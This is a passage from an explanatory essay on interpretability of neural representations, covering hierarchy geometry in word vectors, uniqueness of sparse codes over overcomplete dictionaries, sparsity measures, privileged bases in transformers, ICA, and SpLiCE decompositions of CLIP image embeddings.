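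The explanation lies partly in a step called whitening, which Park and colleagues apply to the unembedding vectors before measuring any angles. Whitening shifts and rescales the vectors until they vary equally in all directions, and this pushes them towards being perpendicular to one another. Suppose it succeeded completely, and take three words with perpendicular vectors a, b and c of length 1. Invent a category that contains all three, represented by their average, p = (a + b + c)/3, and a subcategory that contains only the first. Then

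p · (a − p) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0.

The step from category to subcategory is perpendicular to the category, exactly as the theory of hierarchies predicts, but the same calculation gives this result for any set of words and any subset of it. A real vocabulary has far more words than the space has dimensions, so its vectors cannot all be exactly perpendicular. But random vectors come close, because the cosine between two of them in n dimensions is typically around 1/√n, or 0.02 for the 2,048 dimensions of Gemma 2B. Random vectors also readily form polytopes, because a random vector in so many dimensions almost never falls inside the shape spanned by a modest number of others. They would also satisfy Jiang and colleagues' further prediction that independent concepts get nearly perpendicular directions.

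The criticism rules out the right angles as evidence, but hierarchies could still shape the representations in some other way. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) confirmed that words closer together in WordNet's hierarchy co-occur more often, with the excess falling roughly exponentially with distance. From this pattern, they derived the main axes of variation among the word vectors for an idealized tree in which every concept has two subconcepts. The first axis is nearly constant across the tree. The next separates the two largest branches, such as plants and animals, and later ones separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. The prediction held in word2vec vectors and in Gemma 2B's unembedding vectors, with and without whitening.

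In one comparison with chance, Nava and Wyart repeated the right-angle measurement with the wrong parent for each concept, and the angles moved well away from 90°. This does not answer Golechha and colleagues' objection, because the same would happen if all word vectors were perpendicular and meaningless. The measurement would then give a cosine of about −0.45 instead of 0 for a category of 100 words and an unrelated one of 25, because they share no words. In another comparison, Nava and Wyart shuffled which vector belonged to which word and measured how well the main axes matched the predicted ones. The true assignment matched substantially better across many hierarchies. This is stronger evidence, because perpendicular vectors of equal length vary equally in all directions, so they have no main axes and would have failed the test.

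The vectors therefore contain some information about hierarchy. Nava and Wyart interpret this as a result of pairwise word statistics that need not reflect any special mechanism for handling categories in the model.

### One direction at a time

These methods don't measure how many directions are active at once, because each isolates one part of the sum. Subtracting "king" from "queen" cancels every term the two words share, however many there are. A good probe vector cancels the terms of the other features. Steering changes one weight and leaves the others unchanged, whether or not they are zero. Bangachev and colleagues accordingly treat the claim about vector differences and the claim about sparse sums as two formulations of the hypothesis. In Korchinski and colleagues' model, the first holds without the second. Every word has the value +1 or −1 on every attribute, so no code contains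 a zero, yet the analogies hold exactly.

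## Why a decomposition always exists, and when a sparse one is unique

We can nearly always write a representation as a weighted sum of known directions, whatever the network has learned. One way to count the active directions is to count the terms in this sum, but the result depends on which of the many possible sums we choose. The examples below use n = 15,000 atoms in d = 512 dimensions, the sizes of a dictionary of word embeddings for the image model CLIP.

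### Existence is a fact about the dictionary

If the 15,000 atoms span the 512-dimensional space, meaning that they do not all lie in a lower-dimensional subspace, then every vector has an exact code. To find one, we can go through the atoms in order and keep each one that is not a weighted sum of those already kept. This yields exactly 512 independent atoms, because if it yielded fewer, the whole dictionary would lie in the smaller subspace they span. The kept atoms form a basis, so every vector is a weighted sum of them, and giving the other 14,488 atoms a weight of zero completes the code.

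The argument doesn't depend on where the vector comes from, so it applies equally to the embedding of a photograph, the output of an untrained network, or 512 numbers from a random number generator. It would also hold if someone shuffled the words attached to the atoms. The substantive claim is that a few features suffice, since one can typically write any activation as a weighted sum of any d arbitrarily chosen features, as Hänni, Mendel and Kozaronek (2023) point out in *Decomposing Activations into Features*.

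Each vector also has infinitely many exact codes. If a list of weights c produces the zero vector, adding c to any code doesn't change the vector it builds. Such lists solve 512 independent equations in 15,000 unknowns, so they form a space of 15,000 − 512 = 14,488 dimensions. The exact codes of a single vector form a family with the same number of dimensions. In the earlier tennis example, with four atoms in three dimensions, the family has one dimension, and the three codes given there differ by multiples of (2/3, 2/3, 1/3, −1).

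These codes differ greatly in how many atoms they use. If the atoms are random, any 512 of them form a basis, and the number of ways to choose 512 atoms from 15,000 has 968 digits. Each choice gives an exact code with at most 512 non-zero weights. The code with the smallest sum of squared weights normally uses all 15,000 atoms. It is z = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹f, where the columns of A are the atoms. We therefore can't say how many atoms a vector "contains" without a rule for selecting the code.

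### Non-negative weights

Many methods allow only non-negative weights because a negative weight, such as −2 units of tennis, is hard to interpret. Some vectors may then have no decomposition. The four atoms in the tennis example have no negative entries, so no sum of them with non-negative weights equals (−1, 0, 2).

A dictionary positively spans the space if every vector is a sum of its atoms with non-negative weights. This holds when the atoms span the space and some combination of them, with every weight strictly positive, equals zero. Because the atoms span the space, every vector has an exact code, possibly with negative weights. Adding a large enough multiple of the zero combination makes every weight positive without changing the vector. For example, the three axes a₁, a₂ and a₃ and a new atom a₅ = −(1, 1, 1)/√3 satisfy a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + √3a₅ = 0. Adding this combination to −a₁ + 2a₃,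 which is a code for (−1, 0, 2), gives the non-negative code a₂ + 3a₃ + √3a₅.

The atoms positively span the space only if they do not all lie on one side of a hyperplane through the origin. With 15,000 random directions in 512 dimensions, this condition is practically certain to hold. Word vectors may all point partly in the same direction, but subtracting their average fixes this, because the centred vectors add up to zero and therefore positively span whatever space they span.

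By Carathéodory's theorem, a non-negative code never needs more than d atoms, which here is 512. If a code has more than 512 positive weights, its atoms are linearly dependent, so some combination of them with at least one positive weight equals zero (if none is positive, we can reverse all the signs). We can subtract a growing multiple of this combination from the code until the first weight reaches zero. This removes an atom without changing the vector or making any weight negative, and we can repeat it until at most 512 atoms remain. An exact, non-negative code with at most 512 atoms therefore exists for practically any dictionary of this size after centring, so we learn nothing about the network by finding one.

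### Short approximations are cheap

Researchers usually accept some reconstruction error in return for a much shorter code. The standard greedy method, orthogonal matching pursuit, starts with an empty code, so the residual (the part of the vector not yet explained) is the whole vector. At each step it adds the atom that best matches the residual, refits all the weights by least squares, and computes a new residual. It stops when the residual is small enough.

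Random atoms, which cannot mean anything, provide a baseline for comparison. The cosine between a fixed vector and a random direction in 512 dimensions is roughly normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√512 ≈ 0.044. Among 15,000 random atoms, the largest cosine is typically about 3.95 standard deviations above the mean, or about 0.175. So if only positive weights are allowed, the best atom explains about 3% of the vector's squared length.

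If we treat each residual as a fresh random vector, each step removes about 3% of the remaining squared length. After twenty steps, 0.9695²⁰ ≈ 0.54 of the original squared length remains. The reconstruction captures the other 46%, so its cosine with the original vector is √0.46 ≈ 0.68. If negative weights are allowed, the best single atom has a cosine of 0.18 with the vector, and twenty atoms reach about 0.70.

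This rough estimate is probably too high. Each step barely changes the residual, so the next atom comes from nearly the same ranking with the best one removed. Taking the twenty atoms closest to the original vector all at once gives a more cautious estimate. These atoms all point partly towards the vector, so they partly duplicate one another, and with positive weights they reach a cosine of only about 0.56. The true value for greedy fitting should lie between the two estimates.

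Twenty atoms chosen from 15,000 random directions could reconstruct an embedding with a cosine of about 0.6, so reaching 0.6 with twenty words does not by itself show that the embedding consists of those words. Real atoms and embeddings are not spread evenly over all directions, so the cosine achievable by chance has to be measured for each dictionary.

### When a sparse code is the only one

There are conditions under which a sparse code has no rivals. The best-known one comes from Donoho and Elad (2003), in *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization*, and it depends on the coherence μ of the dictionary, the largest absolute cosine between two different atoms. If a vector has an exact code with k non-zero weights, and

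k < (1 + 1/μ)/2,

then every other exact code of that vector has more non-zero weights.

The proof is short. Suppose p atoms are dependent, so that c₁a₁ + … + c_p a_p = 0 with no weight equal to zero, and number them so that c₁ is the largest in absolute value. Taking the dot product of this equation with a₁ gives

c₁ = −(c₂ a₂·a₁ + … + c_p a_p·a₁).

Each of the p − 1 terms on the right is at most μ|c₁| in absolute value, so 1 ≤ (p − 1)μ, or p ≥ 1 + 1/μ. A combination of fewer atoms with non-zero weights therefore cannot equal zero. If one vector had two different codes, each with at most k non-zero weights, subtracting one from the other would give a combination of at most 2k atoms that equals zero, as in Peng and colleagues' argument. This would require 2k ≥ 1 + 1/μ, which contradicts the condition.

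With more atoms than dimensions, the coherence cannot be zero. The Welch bound gives the lowest value it could have:

μ ≥ √((n − d)/(d(n − 1))).

The lower bound on the largest absolute cosine between two atoms follows from the table of all their dot products. The table has rank at most d and n ones on its diagonal, so its squared entries add up to at least n²/d. Subtracting the diagonal and dividing by the n(n − 1) remaining entries gives a lower bound on the average squared cosine. The largest squared cosine is at least the average, so taking the square root gives the bound. For 15,000 atoms in 512 dimensions, it is 0.043.

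| Dictionary of 15,000 atoms in 512 dimensions | Coherence | Largest k with guaranteed uniqueness |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest coherence the Welch bound permits | 0.043 | 12 |
| Random atoms (estimate) | about 0.25 | 2 |
| Any dictionary with one pair at cosine 0.9 | at least 0.9 | 1 |

A dictionary of common words contains near-synonyms such as "sofa" and "couch". If one such pair has a cosine similarity of 0.9, the theorem guarantees only that no vector is a multiple of two different atoms.

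The condition guarantees that a vector has *at most* one code with k atoms, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists, and most vectors have none. Any 511 atoms span a subspace with no volume in 512 dimensions, just as a plane has no volume in ordinary space. A finite dictionary has only finitely many of these subspaces, so a vector drawn at random lies in none of them and needs 512 atoms for an exact code. An exact code with 12 atoms would therefore be very strong evidence of structure. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, use guarantees of this kind to argue that one can recover features from networks. They assume that the underlying features are sparse, and they point out that the theory also requires a known dictionary, which they call unrealistic. Whether a learned dictionary is itself unique is a separate question.

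Nor do network representations have exact sparse codes in practice. Once one accepts an error, uniqueness gives way to stability, meaning that different sparse codes for the same vector must at least be close to one another. Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov (2006), in *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise*, observe that finding sparse codes is in general unstable when there is noise, but show that it becomes stable if the code is sparse enough and the dictionary is favourable. Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009), in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals*, give a version with explicit numbers. If a code with k atoms satisfies the coherence condition and reconstructs the vector to within an error δ, then the sparsest code within the same error differs from it by at most

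2δ/√(1 − μ(2k − 1)).

For a vector of length 1, five atoms and the lowest possible coherence, an error of 0.1 means the two codes can differ by at most 0.26, which is a useful guarantee. The twenty random atoms above left an error of about 0.73, which raises the bound to 1.9. That is more than the distance between two entirely different codes that fit equally well, so the bound guarantees nothing.

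### Why the guarantee is pessimistic

The coherence condition has to hold for every vector that k atoms could build, so the proof allows for the case where every other atom in use overlaps with a₁ as much as the most overlapping pair in the dictionary, and the signs make all the overlaps add up. Typical overlaps are much smaller and partly cancel.

In the earlier tennis example, the tennis and victory atoms have a cosine of 2/3, so the theorem guarantees uniqueness only for k = 1. But the headline's code (1, 0, 0, 3), with k = 2, is still the only exact code of that vector with two atoms. Only special vectors have two such codes. One is the earlier counterexample, which scales up to (1, 1, 0) and then has the codes (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, −0.5, 1.5).

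Part of the gap arises because coherence depends only on the dictionary's most similar pair of atoms. A sharper condition uses the spark, the smallest number of atoms that are linearly dependent. The second half of the proof shows that an exact code with k atoms is the unique sparsest code whenever k is less than half the spark. For random atoms, the spark is d + 1 = 513, so this holds for up to 256 atoms, while the coherence condition guarantees it only up to 2. But computing the spark of a given dictionary requires searching through subsets of its atoms, and the result applies only to exact codes. Tropp's *Greed is Good* uses cumulative coherence, which adds up the cosines between one atom and several others. If one pair of atoms had a cosine of 0.4 and all other pairs 0.04, ordinary coherence would guarantee uniqueness only for k = 1, while Tropp's condition would guarantee it up to k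 = 3.

Bruckstein and colleagues measured the gap in a simulation with 200 random atoms in 100 dimensions. The coherence was 0.424, which guarantees recovery only for k = 1. For each k, they built 100 vectors from k randomly chosen atoms with random weights, then tried to recover the codes with the greedy method and with basis pursuit, which selects the exact code with the smallest sum of absolute weights. Both methods found the right code for k up to 26. With added noise a tenth as long as the vector, both still did well up to about k = 15.

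For large random dictionaries with many more atoms than dimensions, basis pursuit goes from nearly always succeeding to nearly always failing at around k = d/(2 ln(n/d)). With 512 dimensions and 15,000 atoms, that is about 76. But these results assume the vector was built from k atoms, so they only describe how easily a sparse code can be found if one exists.

The restricted isometry property explains much of this success. It requires that any code with few non-zero weights produce a vector of nearly the same length as the code, so that small groups of atoms behave almost as if they were perpendicular. Peng and colleagues' requirement that a dictionary be "well-behaved" is the lower bound in this property, which limits how much shorter the vector can be than the code. Bruckstein and colleagues report that if the lengths agree to within 41% for all codes with up to 2k non-zero weights, basis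 pursuit recovers every code with k of them, and recovery remains stable under noise. With high probability, random dictionaries have the property for values of k that grow in proportion to d, as long as the ratio of atoms to dimensions stays fixed. Guarantees based on coherence only hold for k up to about √d/2 when there are many more atoms than dimensions.

Restricted isometry is still a worst-case property, and near-synonyms violate it too. A code that gives "sofa" a weight of 1/√2 and "couch" a weight of −1/√2 has length 1, but if the two atoms have a cosine of 0.9, the vector it produces has length √0.1 ≈ 0.32, well below the 0.59 that the condition requires. One such pair is enough to rule out the guarantee, even for k = 1. The guarantee does not account for how little practical damage this may do, since the ambiguity can be limited to how a code divides its weight between two words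 with much the same meaning.

Requiring non-negative weights can make a code unique even when the coherence condition doesn't guarantee it. Of the two codes for (1, 1, 0) above, only (1, 1, 0, 0) is non-negative. Using the victory atom would add some France content, and only a negative weight on the France atom could remove it. *A Sparse and Non-Negative Solution of Ax=b is Necessarily Unique* (Elad, Zibulevsky and Bruckstein, 2008) shows that if all the atoms have a positive dot product with some common direction, a sufficiently sparse non-negative code is the only non-negative code of its vector, sparse or not.

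That condition cannot hold when the atoms positively span the space. If a combination of the atoms with strictly positive weights equals zero, adding it to any non-negative code gives another non-negative code for the same vector. *A Unique "Nonnegative" Solution to an Underdetermined System* (2010) states the common direction as a necessary condition for uniqueness. Centring the word vectors therefore gives every vector in their span more than one non-negative code, so uniqueness has to come from limiting the number of atoms in the code.

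### What linear readout costs

Even if a sparse code exists and is unique, the next layer of a network may not be able to recover it. Basis pursuit solves an optimization problem for each vector, whereas a probe computes a single dot product. Garg and colleagues calculated how many dimensions each kind of readout needs when at most k of m features are active.

- With nonlinear decoding, a number of dimensions proportional to k log(m/k) is enough to recover every weight exactly. They take this result from earlier work on compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements.
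- With linear readout to within an error ε, a number proportional to k² log m is enough, and at least (k²/log k) log(m/k), up to a constant factor, is necessary. The constants depend on ε, and the lower bound assumes that m is greater than 5k³/ε².

In both cases, the number of dimensions needed grows only logarithmically with the number of features, so a layer can store exponentially many features relative to its dimensions. Doubling the number of active features, k, roughly doubles the dimensions needed for nonlinear decoding and roughly quadruples those needed for linear readout.

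The upper bound for linear readout comes from using random atoms as their own probe vectors and keeping every unwanted dot product below ε/k, the limit derived earlier. The construction needs about 61,000 dimensions to guarantee this for 15,000 features with k = 20 and ε = 0.5.

The lower bound must also hold for cleverer choices of probe vectors. The dot products of all probe vectors with all representation vectors form an m × m matrix of rank at most d. A matrix with ones on its diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must have high rank, so if d is too small, every sufficiently large group of features contains a pair that interferes. A theorem about graphs then shows that some probe vector picks up interference from at least 2k other features. At least k of these shift its reading in the same direction, and an input that activates those k features causes an error of more than ε in the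 reading.

With 512 dimensions and 15,000 random atoms, a linear readout that takes the dot product of each atom with the vector already makes many errors on typical inputs. If twenty features are active, each with a weight of 1, the interference in a reading has a standard deviation of about √(20/512) ≈ 0.2. A threshold of 0.5 catches nearly all of the twenty active features, but it also flags about 85 inactive ones because there are so many of them. Basis pursuit, which is nonlinear, starts to fail only at 76 active features, so it should recover the code here.

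Garg and colleagues prove that the lower bound still applies when each feature is either present or absent and each probe only has to put its feature on the right side of a threshold. The bound also covers probes with a constant term and an increasing activation function.

Linear readout does not require low coherence, however. Garg and colleagues construct a dictionary by taking a set of nearly perpendicular atoms and adding the same multiple of one shared vector to each. When the multiple is 3, any two of the new atoms have a cosine of about 0.9, so the coherence condition guarantees uniqueness only for k = 1. Suitable probe vectors that are nearly perpendicular to the shared vector can still read every feature, though the construction increases the number of dimensions needed by a constant factor. A dictionary's high coherence therefore doesn't show that its features are hard to distinguish.

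## Measuring sparsity on the neuron basis

Researchers use several measures of sparsity, and these can disagree about which of two codes is sparser. For a code with N weights, ignoring their signs, the common ones are:

- The number of non-zero weights, k.
- The number of weights above some threshold.
- The Hoyer measure, (√N − L1/L2)/(√N − 1), where L1 is the sum of the weights and L2 is the square root of the sum of their squares. It is 0 when all weights are equal and 1 when only one is non-zero.
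- The Gini index, which economists use to measure inequality of wealth. With the weights sorted from smallest, c₁, to largest, c_N, it is 1 − 2·Σ(cᵢ/L1)·(N − i + ½)/N. If m weights are equal and the rest are zero, this comes to 1 − m/N.
- Kurtosis, N·Σcᵢ⁴/(Σcᵢ²)². A long list of normally distributed numbers with mean zero has a kurtosis of 3, and excess kurtosis is the kurtosis minus 3.

As an invented example, suppose two codes have ten weights each, A = (3, 3, 3, 3, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) and B = (10, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1).

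| Measure | A | B | Sparser code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-zero weights | 4 | 10 | A |
| Weights above 2 | 4 | 1 | B |
| Hoyer | 0.54 | 0.62 | B |
| Gini | 0.60 | 0.43 | A |
| Excess kurtosis | −0.5 | 5.4 | B |

(Statistical software usually subtracts the mean before computing kurtosis. This changes the last row to −1.8 and 5.1, with the same ranking.)

The right ranking depends on whether the nine small weights in B are noise. If they are, B has one feature and is the sparser code. If the network uses all nine, B isn't sparse.

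The count of non-zero weights counts a weight of 0.000001 the same as a weight of 10, so a little noise makes every code look dense. A threshold solves this, but the result then depends on the threshold. For example, B has one weight above 2 and ten above 0.5. Kurtosis uses fourth powers, so the few largest weights nearly determine it. It can also be low for a sparse code. If the non-zero weights are all the same size, two thirds of the weights must be zero before kurtosis reaches 3, the value for a Gaussian code with no zeros.

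*Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (Hurley and Rickard, 2008) checked fifteen measures against six requirements, four of them from the economics of inequality. Moving weight from a larger entry to a smaller one should lower the measure, and so should adding the same amount to every entry. Rescaling the code or writing it out twice should leave the measure unchanged. Making one entry very large should raise it, and so should appending a zero. Only the Gini index met all six requirements. The Hoyer measure failed only on duplication (A written out twice scores 0.47 instead of 0.54). Kurtosis failed the requirement about moving weight. For example, (0.31, 0.99, 2) is slightly more equal than (0.3, 1, 2), but its kurtosis is higher (1.976 against 1.969).

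Because appending zeros to a code raises its Gini index, a code on an overcomplete dictionary can score higher even when it uses more atoms. In 512 dimensions, an exact code on at most 512 of 15,000 atoms always exists, and its Gini index is at least 1 − 512/15,000 ≈ 0.966. A code with twenty equal weights on 512 neurons scores lower, at 1 − 20/512 ≈ 0.961. We should therefore compare Gini indices only between dictionaries of the same size.

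### Few atoms per input, or few inputs per atom

Suppose we write the codes of many inputs in a table, with a row for each input and a column for each atom. We can measure sparsity along a row, by counting how many atoms one input uses, or along a column, by counting how many inputs use one atom. The sparsity claim is about the first kind, which neuroscientists call population sparseness, and not the second, which they call lifetime sparseness.

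The average share of zeros is the same across rows (inputs) as across columns (atoms), because both averages equal the share of zeros in the whole table. But the shares in individual rows and columns can be very different. For example, with 1,000 inputs and 100 atoms, if every input uses the same five atoms, each row is 95% zeros, but five columns contain no zeros and the other 95 contain only zeros. If ten inputs use all 100 atoms and the other 990 use none, each column is 99% zeros, but ten rows contain no zeros. So if we find a neuron that responds only to photographs of lamps, we still know little about how many other neurons respond to those photographs.

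### What a value of k leaves out

A report that a representation "consists of twenty atoms" is missing the reconstruction error and the size of the dictionary. The error matters because twenty random atoms already reconstruct an arbitrary vector with a cosine of about 0.6, as estimated earlier. The size matters because a choice from a longer list carries more information. There are n!/(20!(n − 20)!) ways to choose 20 atoms from n, and the base-2 logarithm of this number is how many bits it takes to name the choice:

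- from 15,000 atoms, 20 × 13.873 − 61.08 − 0.02 ≈ 216 bits
- from 512 atoms, 20 × 9 − 61.08 − 0.54 ≈ 118 bits

The first term is the number of bits needed to name twenty atoms one after another. We subtract log₂(20!) ≈ 61.08 because their order doesn't matter, and the small last term because no atom can appear twice.

The 216 bits that identify twenty atoms from the large dictionary could instead identify 45 of the 512 neurons. If we also record each weight with 8 bits, the twenty atoms take about as many bits as 28 neurons.

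We can try this on a vector of 512 independent normally distributed numbers, which has no structure. If we keep its 45 largest entries in absolute value and set the rest to zero, the cosine with the original is about 0.64. With 28 entries, it is about 0.54. Twenty random atoms from the large dictionary do about as well. Moving from neurons to a large dictionary shortens the code considerably even when the vector is pure noise, so a shorter code alone is weak evidence about the network.

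### Rotating the axes

The simplest chosen dictionary is the set of neurons. Its atoms are the coordinate axes, so each representation is its own code. This code always exists, is unique and has no reconstruction error, so the only remaining question is whether it is sparse.

The natural control is a random rotation, which multiplies every representation by the same random orthogonal matrix Q. This changes all the coordinates but preserves every length, distance and angle. No information is lost, because the next layer could undo the rotation by multiplying by Qᵀ. If the neuron axes are no different from random axes, the rotated representations should be just as sparse and the rotated axes just as meaningful.

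Whether we should expect a difference depends on the network's architecture. *Toy Models of Superposition* calls a basis privileged if the architecture makes its directions special, for example by applying an activation function to each neuron separately. Word embeddings have no privileged basis. We could multiply them by any invertible matrix M and build M⁻¹ into the weights that follow, and the model's outputs would stay the same even though the embeddings' coordinates had changed. A privileged basis makes features more likely to align with neurons but doesn't guarantee that they will.

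An activation function can also produce sparsity before any training. ReLU, a common one, sets negative values to zero. If its inputs are normally distributed around zero, as they roughly are in a network with random weights, half of the outputs are zero and their kurtosis is 6. Rotating the outputs lowers the kurtosis to about 3. The rotation test therefore needs an untrained network as a second control for layers of this kind.

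Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found no difference between neurons and random directions in whether their top images seemed to belong together. They selected the images that most activated a single neuron, then those whose activations had the largest dot products with a random direction, using only images the network had not been trained on. The images in each group seemed to belong together, both for a network trained on handwritten digits and for AlexNet, an image classifier. For example, the top images for one neuron were digits with a round lower stroke, and those for one random direction were digits with a round top stroke.

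However, the researchers judged the groups by eye and looked only at the most extreme images. If a network places similar images close together, the images furthest along almost any direction will be neighbours and so resemble one another. The experiment supports the view that directions carry meaning, but it was a weak test of whether neurons carry more than other directions do.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the visual judgment with a count. They used images whose pixels people had labeled with 1,197 concepts, including objects, textures and colors. For each of 256 neurons in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognize places, they marked the image regions where the neuron's activation was in its top 0.5%. They called the neuron a detector for a concept if the overlap between these regions and the ones labeled with that concept was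 more than 4% of their combined area. Then they counted the distinct concepts that had a detector.

A random rotation reduced this count by 80%, and partial rotations reduced it by less. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer follow-up, also reports a significant drop in a second network. This is good evidence that the neurons in these layers are special. But it concerns the columns of the table, since it tests what each neuron responds to. The 4% standard for a detector is also lenient. Klindt and colleagues report from their earlier work that suitable linear combinations of neurons in image networks were on average more interpretable than single neurons.

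### The residual stream

Language models were a harder case. In a transformer, the design behind most of them, each layer reads from and adds to a vector called the residual stream. No activation function acts on this vector directly, and the matrices that layers use to read and write it could be adjusted to cancel any rotation. Its coordinates should therefore be arbitrary. But Tim Dettmers had found that a few coordinates in large models took values up to 20 times larger than any other.

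*Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) computed the kurtosis of the residual stream vector for each token (a word or part of a word) and averaged it over many tokens. The model had 200 million parameters and a residual stream of 1,280 dimensions. If every feature had a random direction, each vector would be a sum of random directions, so its coordinates would be roughly Gaussian, with a kurtosis of 3. The measured average was far higher, but it fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

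They then looked for the cause. Replacing the model's normalization step with one that works the same way in every basis did not remove the effect. Rounding errors were an unlikely explanation, because rotating the whole model barely changed its performance. They also trained a model with a fixed rotation between the residual stream and the layers. The extreme values now appeared in the coordinates inside the layers, while the stream had a kurtosis of about 3.

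That left Adam, the usual training algorithm, as the most likely cause. Adam rescales each weight's update separately, so it treats the coordinate axes differently from other directions, whereas the updates of plain gradient descent rotate along with the weights. The three researchers did not claim to have proved that Adam was the cause. Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, later trained a 12-million-parameter model using stochastic gradient descent, which doesn't rescale each weight's update separately, and found no privileged basis.

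High kurtosis in the residual stream is poor evidence of sparse codes. Suppose 1,279 coordinates are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the remaining one is 20. The kurtosis is then about 74, although the other coordinates are dense. The outlier raises the Gini index only from 0.41 to 0.42. If that coordinate is 20 for every token, it also can't help distinguish one token from another.

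de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, used a test that doesn't depend on a few large values. They ran 627 sentences through 12 language models from six families. For each neuron in one model, they found the most strongly correlated axis in another model and then measured the correlation on sentences they had held back. If the axes were arbitrary, rotating one model would make no difference. The average correlation was 0.27 on the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference is small, but it had the same sign in all 12 pairs of models.

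They found similar differences when they matched the axes to brain scans of people reading the same sentences and to linguistic properties such as correct grammar. A rotation optimized for the purpose did better than the original axes in every model and on every target, usually by a wide margin. In comparisons between pairs of models that differed only in their random seed, the advantage of the original axes was close to zero before training and grew to about 0.014, so training accounts for most of it.

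*Contravariance Theory* (2026) argues that hard tasks have so few solutions that even single neurons end up alike across networks. But de Varda and colleagues point out that, for single neurons, this argument relies on activation functions that act on each neuron, which the residual stream lacks. They suggest that the stream's axes may come from the neurons inside the layers, which do have such functions.

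In the same study, De Varda and colleagues measured sparsity by training linear probes for the linguistic properties and computing the kurtosis of each probe's weights across neurons, after scaling all neurons to the same variance. In every model, the weights were more concentrated on a few neurons on the original axes than after random rotations. This result only concerns the probe weights, because reading one property may take only a few neurons even when the representation of a sentence uses all of them.

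### Why Gaussian codes favour no axes

Independent, normally distributed weights with equal variance have a joint probability density proportional to

exp(−z₁²/2) · exp(−z₂²/2) · … · exp(−z_N²/2) = exp(−‖z‖²/2).

This depends only on the length of z, so rotating the axes doesn't change it. If a network's features had weights like these along perpendicular directions, no analysis of the representations could recover the directions, however much data we had.

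When the weights are sparse, the directions of the features remain visible after a rotation. For example, if two features are each active in one input out of ten, nearly all the inputs with either feature lie on one of two lines. Independent component analysis (ICA) finds such lines in more dimensions. It whitens the data, then searches for the rotation that makes the values along each axis as far from Gaussian as possible. *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings with Automated Word* (2022) justifies the search with the central limit theorem, which implies that a sum of independent variables is closer to a normal distribution than the variables themselves.

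For kurtosis we can make this exact. Suppose independent weights zᵢ have mean 0, variance 1 and excess kurtosis κᵢ, and we measure them along a direction w of length 1. The excess kurtosis of w · z is then

w₁⁴κ₁ + w₂⁴κ₂ + … + w_N⁴κ_N.

A weight that is 0 for 90% of inputs and ±√10 for the rest has an excess kurtosis of 7. This falls to 3.5 along an equal mix of two such weights and to about 0.014 along an equal mix of 512, so the original axes stand out. If all the weights are Gaussian, the excess kurtosis is 0 along every direction. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) uses the same principle to split a neuron's weights into directions that have high kurtosis across the model's vocabulary.

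The formula also shows that a failed rotation test is not evidence against sparsity, because a very sparse code looks Gaussian on axes that mix its features. Even a representation with a single active feature has a kurtosis of about 3 if that feature's direction is random.

ICA finds structure in real embeddings. *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (2023) applied it to 300-dimensional word vectors and obtained axes for topics such as "Italian" and "cars", on which most words had values near zero. Principal component analysis (PCA), which chooses axes by variance alone, gave less clear patterns. ICA should have some advantage over PCA even by chance, because it searches for axes with extreme values. The consistency of the ICA axes across languages is stronger evidence, because chance patterns in one language's vectors would not be expected to recur in another's.

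ICA only changes the basis, so it can find at most as many features as there are dimensions. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore uses it as a baseline to test whether embeddings of places on Earth need an overcomplete dictionary. If the concepts were independent and there were no more of them than dimensions, ICA would be enough to recover them.

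## Image embeddings written as a few words

Unlike the axes that ICA finds, the atoms in a dictionary of word embeddings can far outnumber the dimensions, and each has a name from the start. Such a dictionary can describe images if it is built with CLIP, which consists of an image network and a text network trained so that an image and its caption receive embeddings that point in similar directions. A word therefore has an embedding in the same space as a photograph. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (Bhalla, Oesterling et al., 2024) uses this shared space to write image embeddings as sums of a few word embeddings. The earlier examples with 15,000 atoms in 512 dimensions took their sizes from SpLiCE.

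### From a photograph to a list of words

The words come from the captions of LAION-400m, a large collection of images from the web. After filtering out explicit captions, Bhalla and colleagues ranked single words and two-word phrases by frequency, and pruned the list so that no two atoms had a cosine above 0.9. They also dropped any phrase whose embedding had a cosine above 0.9 with the average of its two words' embeddings. They kept the 10,000 most common words and 5,000 most common phrases that remained. Pruning removes the closest synonyms, but a coherence limit of 0.9 guarantees uniqueness only for codes with a single word.

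CLIP's image and text embeddings also occupy different parts of the space. Two images have an average cosine of about 0.3, as do two texts, but an image and a text have an average cosine near zero. Non-negative sums of word embeddings would therefore point in different directions from the image embeddings. To close this gap, the researchers subtract the average image embedding from each image embedding and the average word embedding from each word embedding, then rescale every result to length 1. The average cosine is then about zero between two images, between two texts, and between an image and a text.

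For a centred image z and a matrix C whose columns are the centred words, SpLiCE finds the non-negative weights that minimize

‖Cw − z‖² + 2λ(w₁ + w₂ + … + w_n).

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is an L1 penalty proportional to the total weight. If the dictionary had only one word, with cosine c to the image, the best weight would be c − λ, or zero if c is less than λ. With λ = 0.2, a word at cosine 0.3 gets a weight of 0.1 and a word at 0.15 gets none. With many words, the same rule applies to each one, but c is replaced by the word's dot product with the part of the image embedding that the other words don't explain. A larger λ therefore gives fewer words. Bhalla and colleagues chose λ so that most images receive between 5 and 20 words.

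They rule out negative weights partly because even antonyms do not point in opposite directions in CLIP. Across 71 pairs of antonyms, the average cosine similarity was 0.72 before centring and 0.14 after, whereas exact opposites would have −1.

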